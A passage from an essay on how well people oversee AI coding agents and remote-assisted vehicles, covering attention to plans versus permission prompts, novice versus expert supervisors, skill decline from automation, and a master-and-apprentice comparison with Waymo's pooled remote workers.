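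Users seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also concern decisions that users know more about. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent that asks about the aim of the work is therefore more likely to get a considered answer than one that asks permission for each command.

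The person who answers may not be an expert. A novice asked to choose between two database designs may have no good reason to prefer either. In the follow-up, a model rated each user's knowledge of the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. The comparison controlled for the type of work and its estimated value, though experts may still have differed from novices in other ways.

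Experts can also lose track of the work they supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand over more of a task to an agent understand less of what it is doing and get less practice at the skills they need to correct it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they have to take over. They also cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests. Their position paper draws on evidence from many kinds of work, so it does not establish how quickly these skills decline in people who supervise coding agents.

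Many users also divide their attention. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when needed. A question from one can arrive while he is thinking about another, and he has to work out what the first agent has been doing before he can answer well.

### A master who knows the apprentice

A master with two or three apprentices has usually seen their earlier work and knows the job they are doing. When one asks a question, the master can tell whether it reflects a larger misunderstanding, and can check the result an hour later. The master also learns which apprentice asks too readily and which one claims to be comfortable when they aren't. By contrast, a remote worker at Waymo sees a car's problem for a few seconds, and the next question may come from a car in another city.

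Pooling the workers has advantages, however. Someone in the pool is usually free, whereas the Norwegian doctor spent four hours trying to reach an orthopaedic surgeon. All the cars run largely the same software, so experience with one helps a worker understand the others. Waymo logs every exchange and can use the records to improve the whole fleet, whereas a master has to teach each apprentice separately. But a worker's wrong answer goes unnoticed unless somebody reviews the records or something goes visibly wrong, as it did with the school bus.
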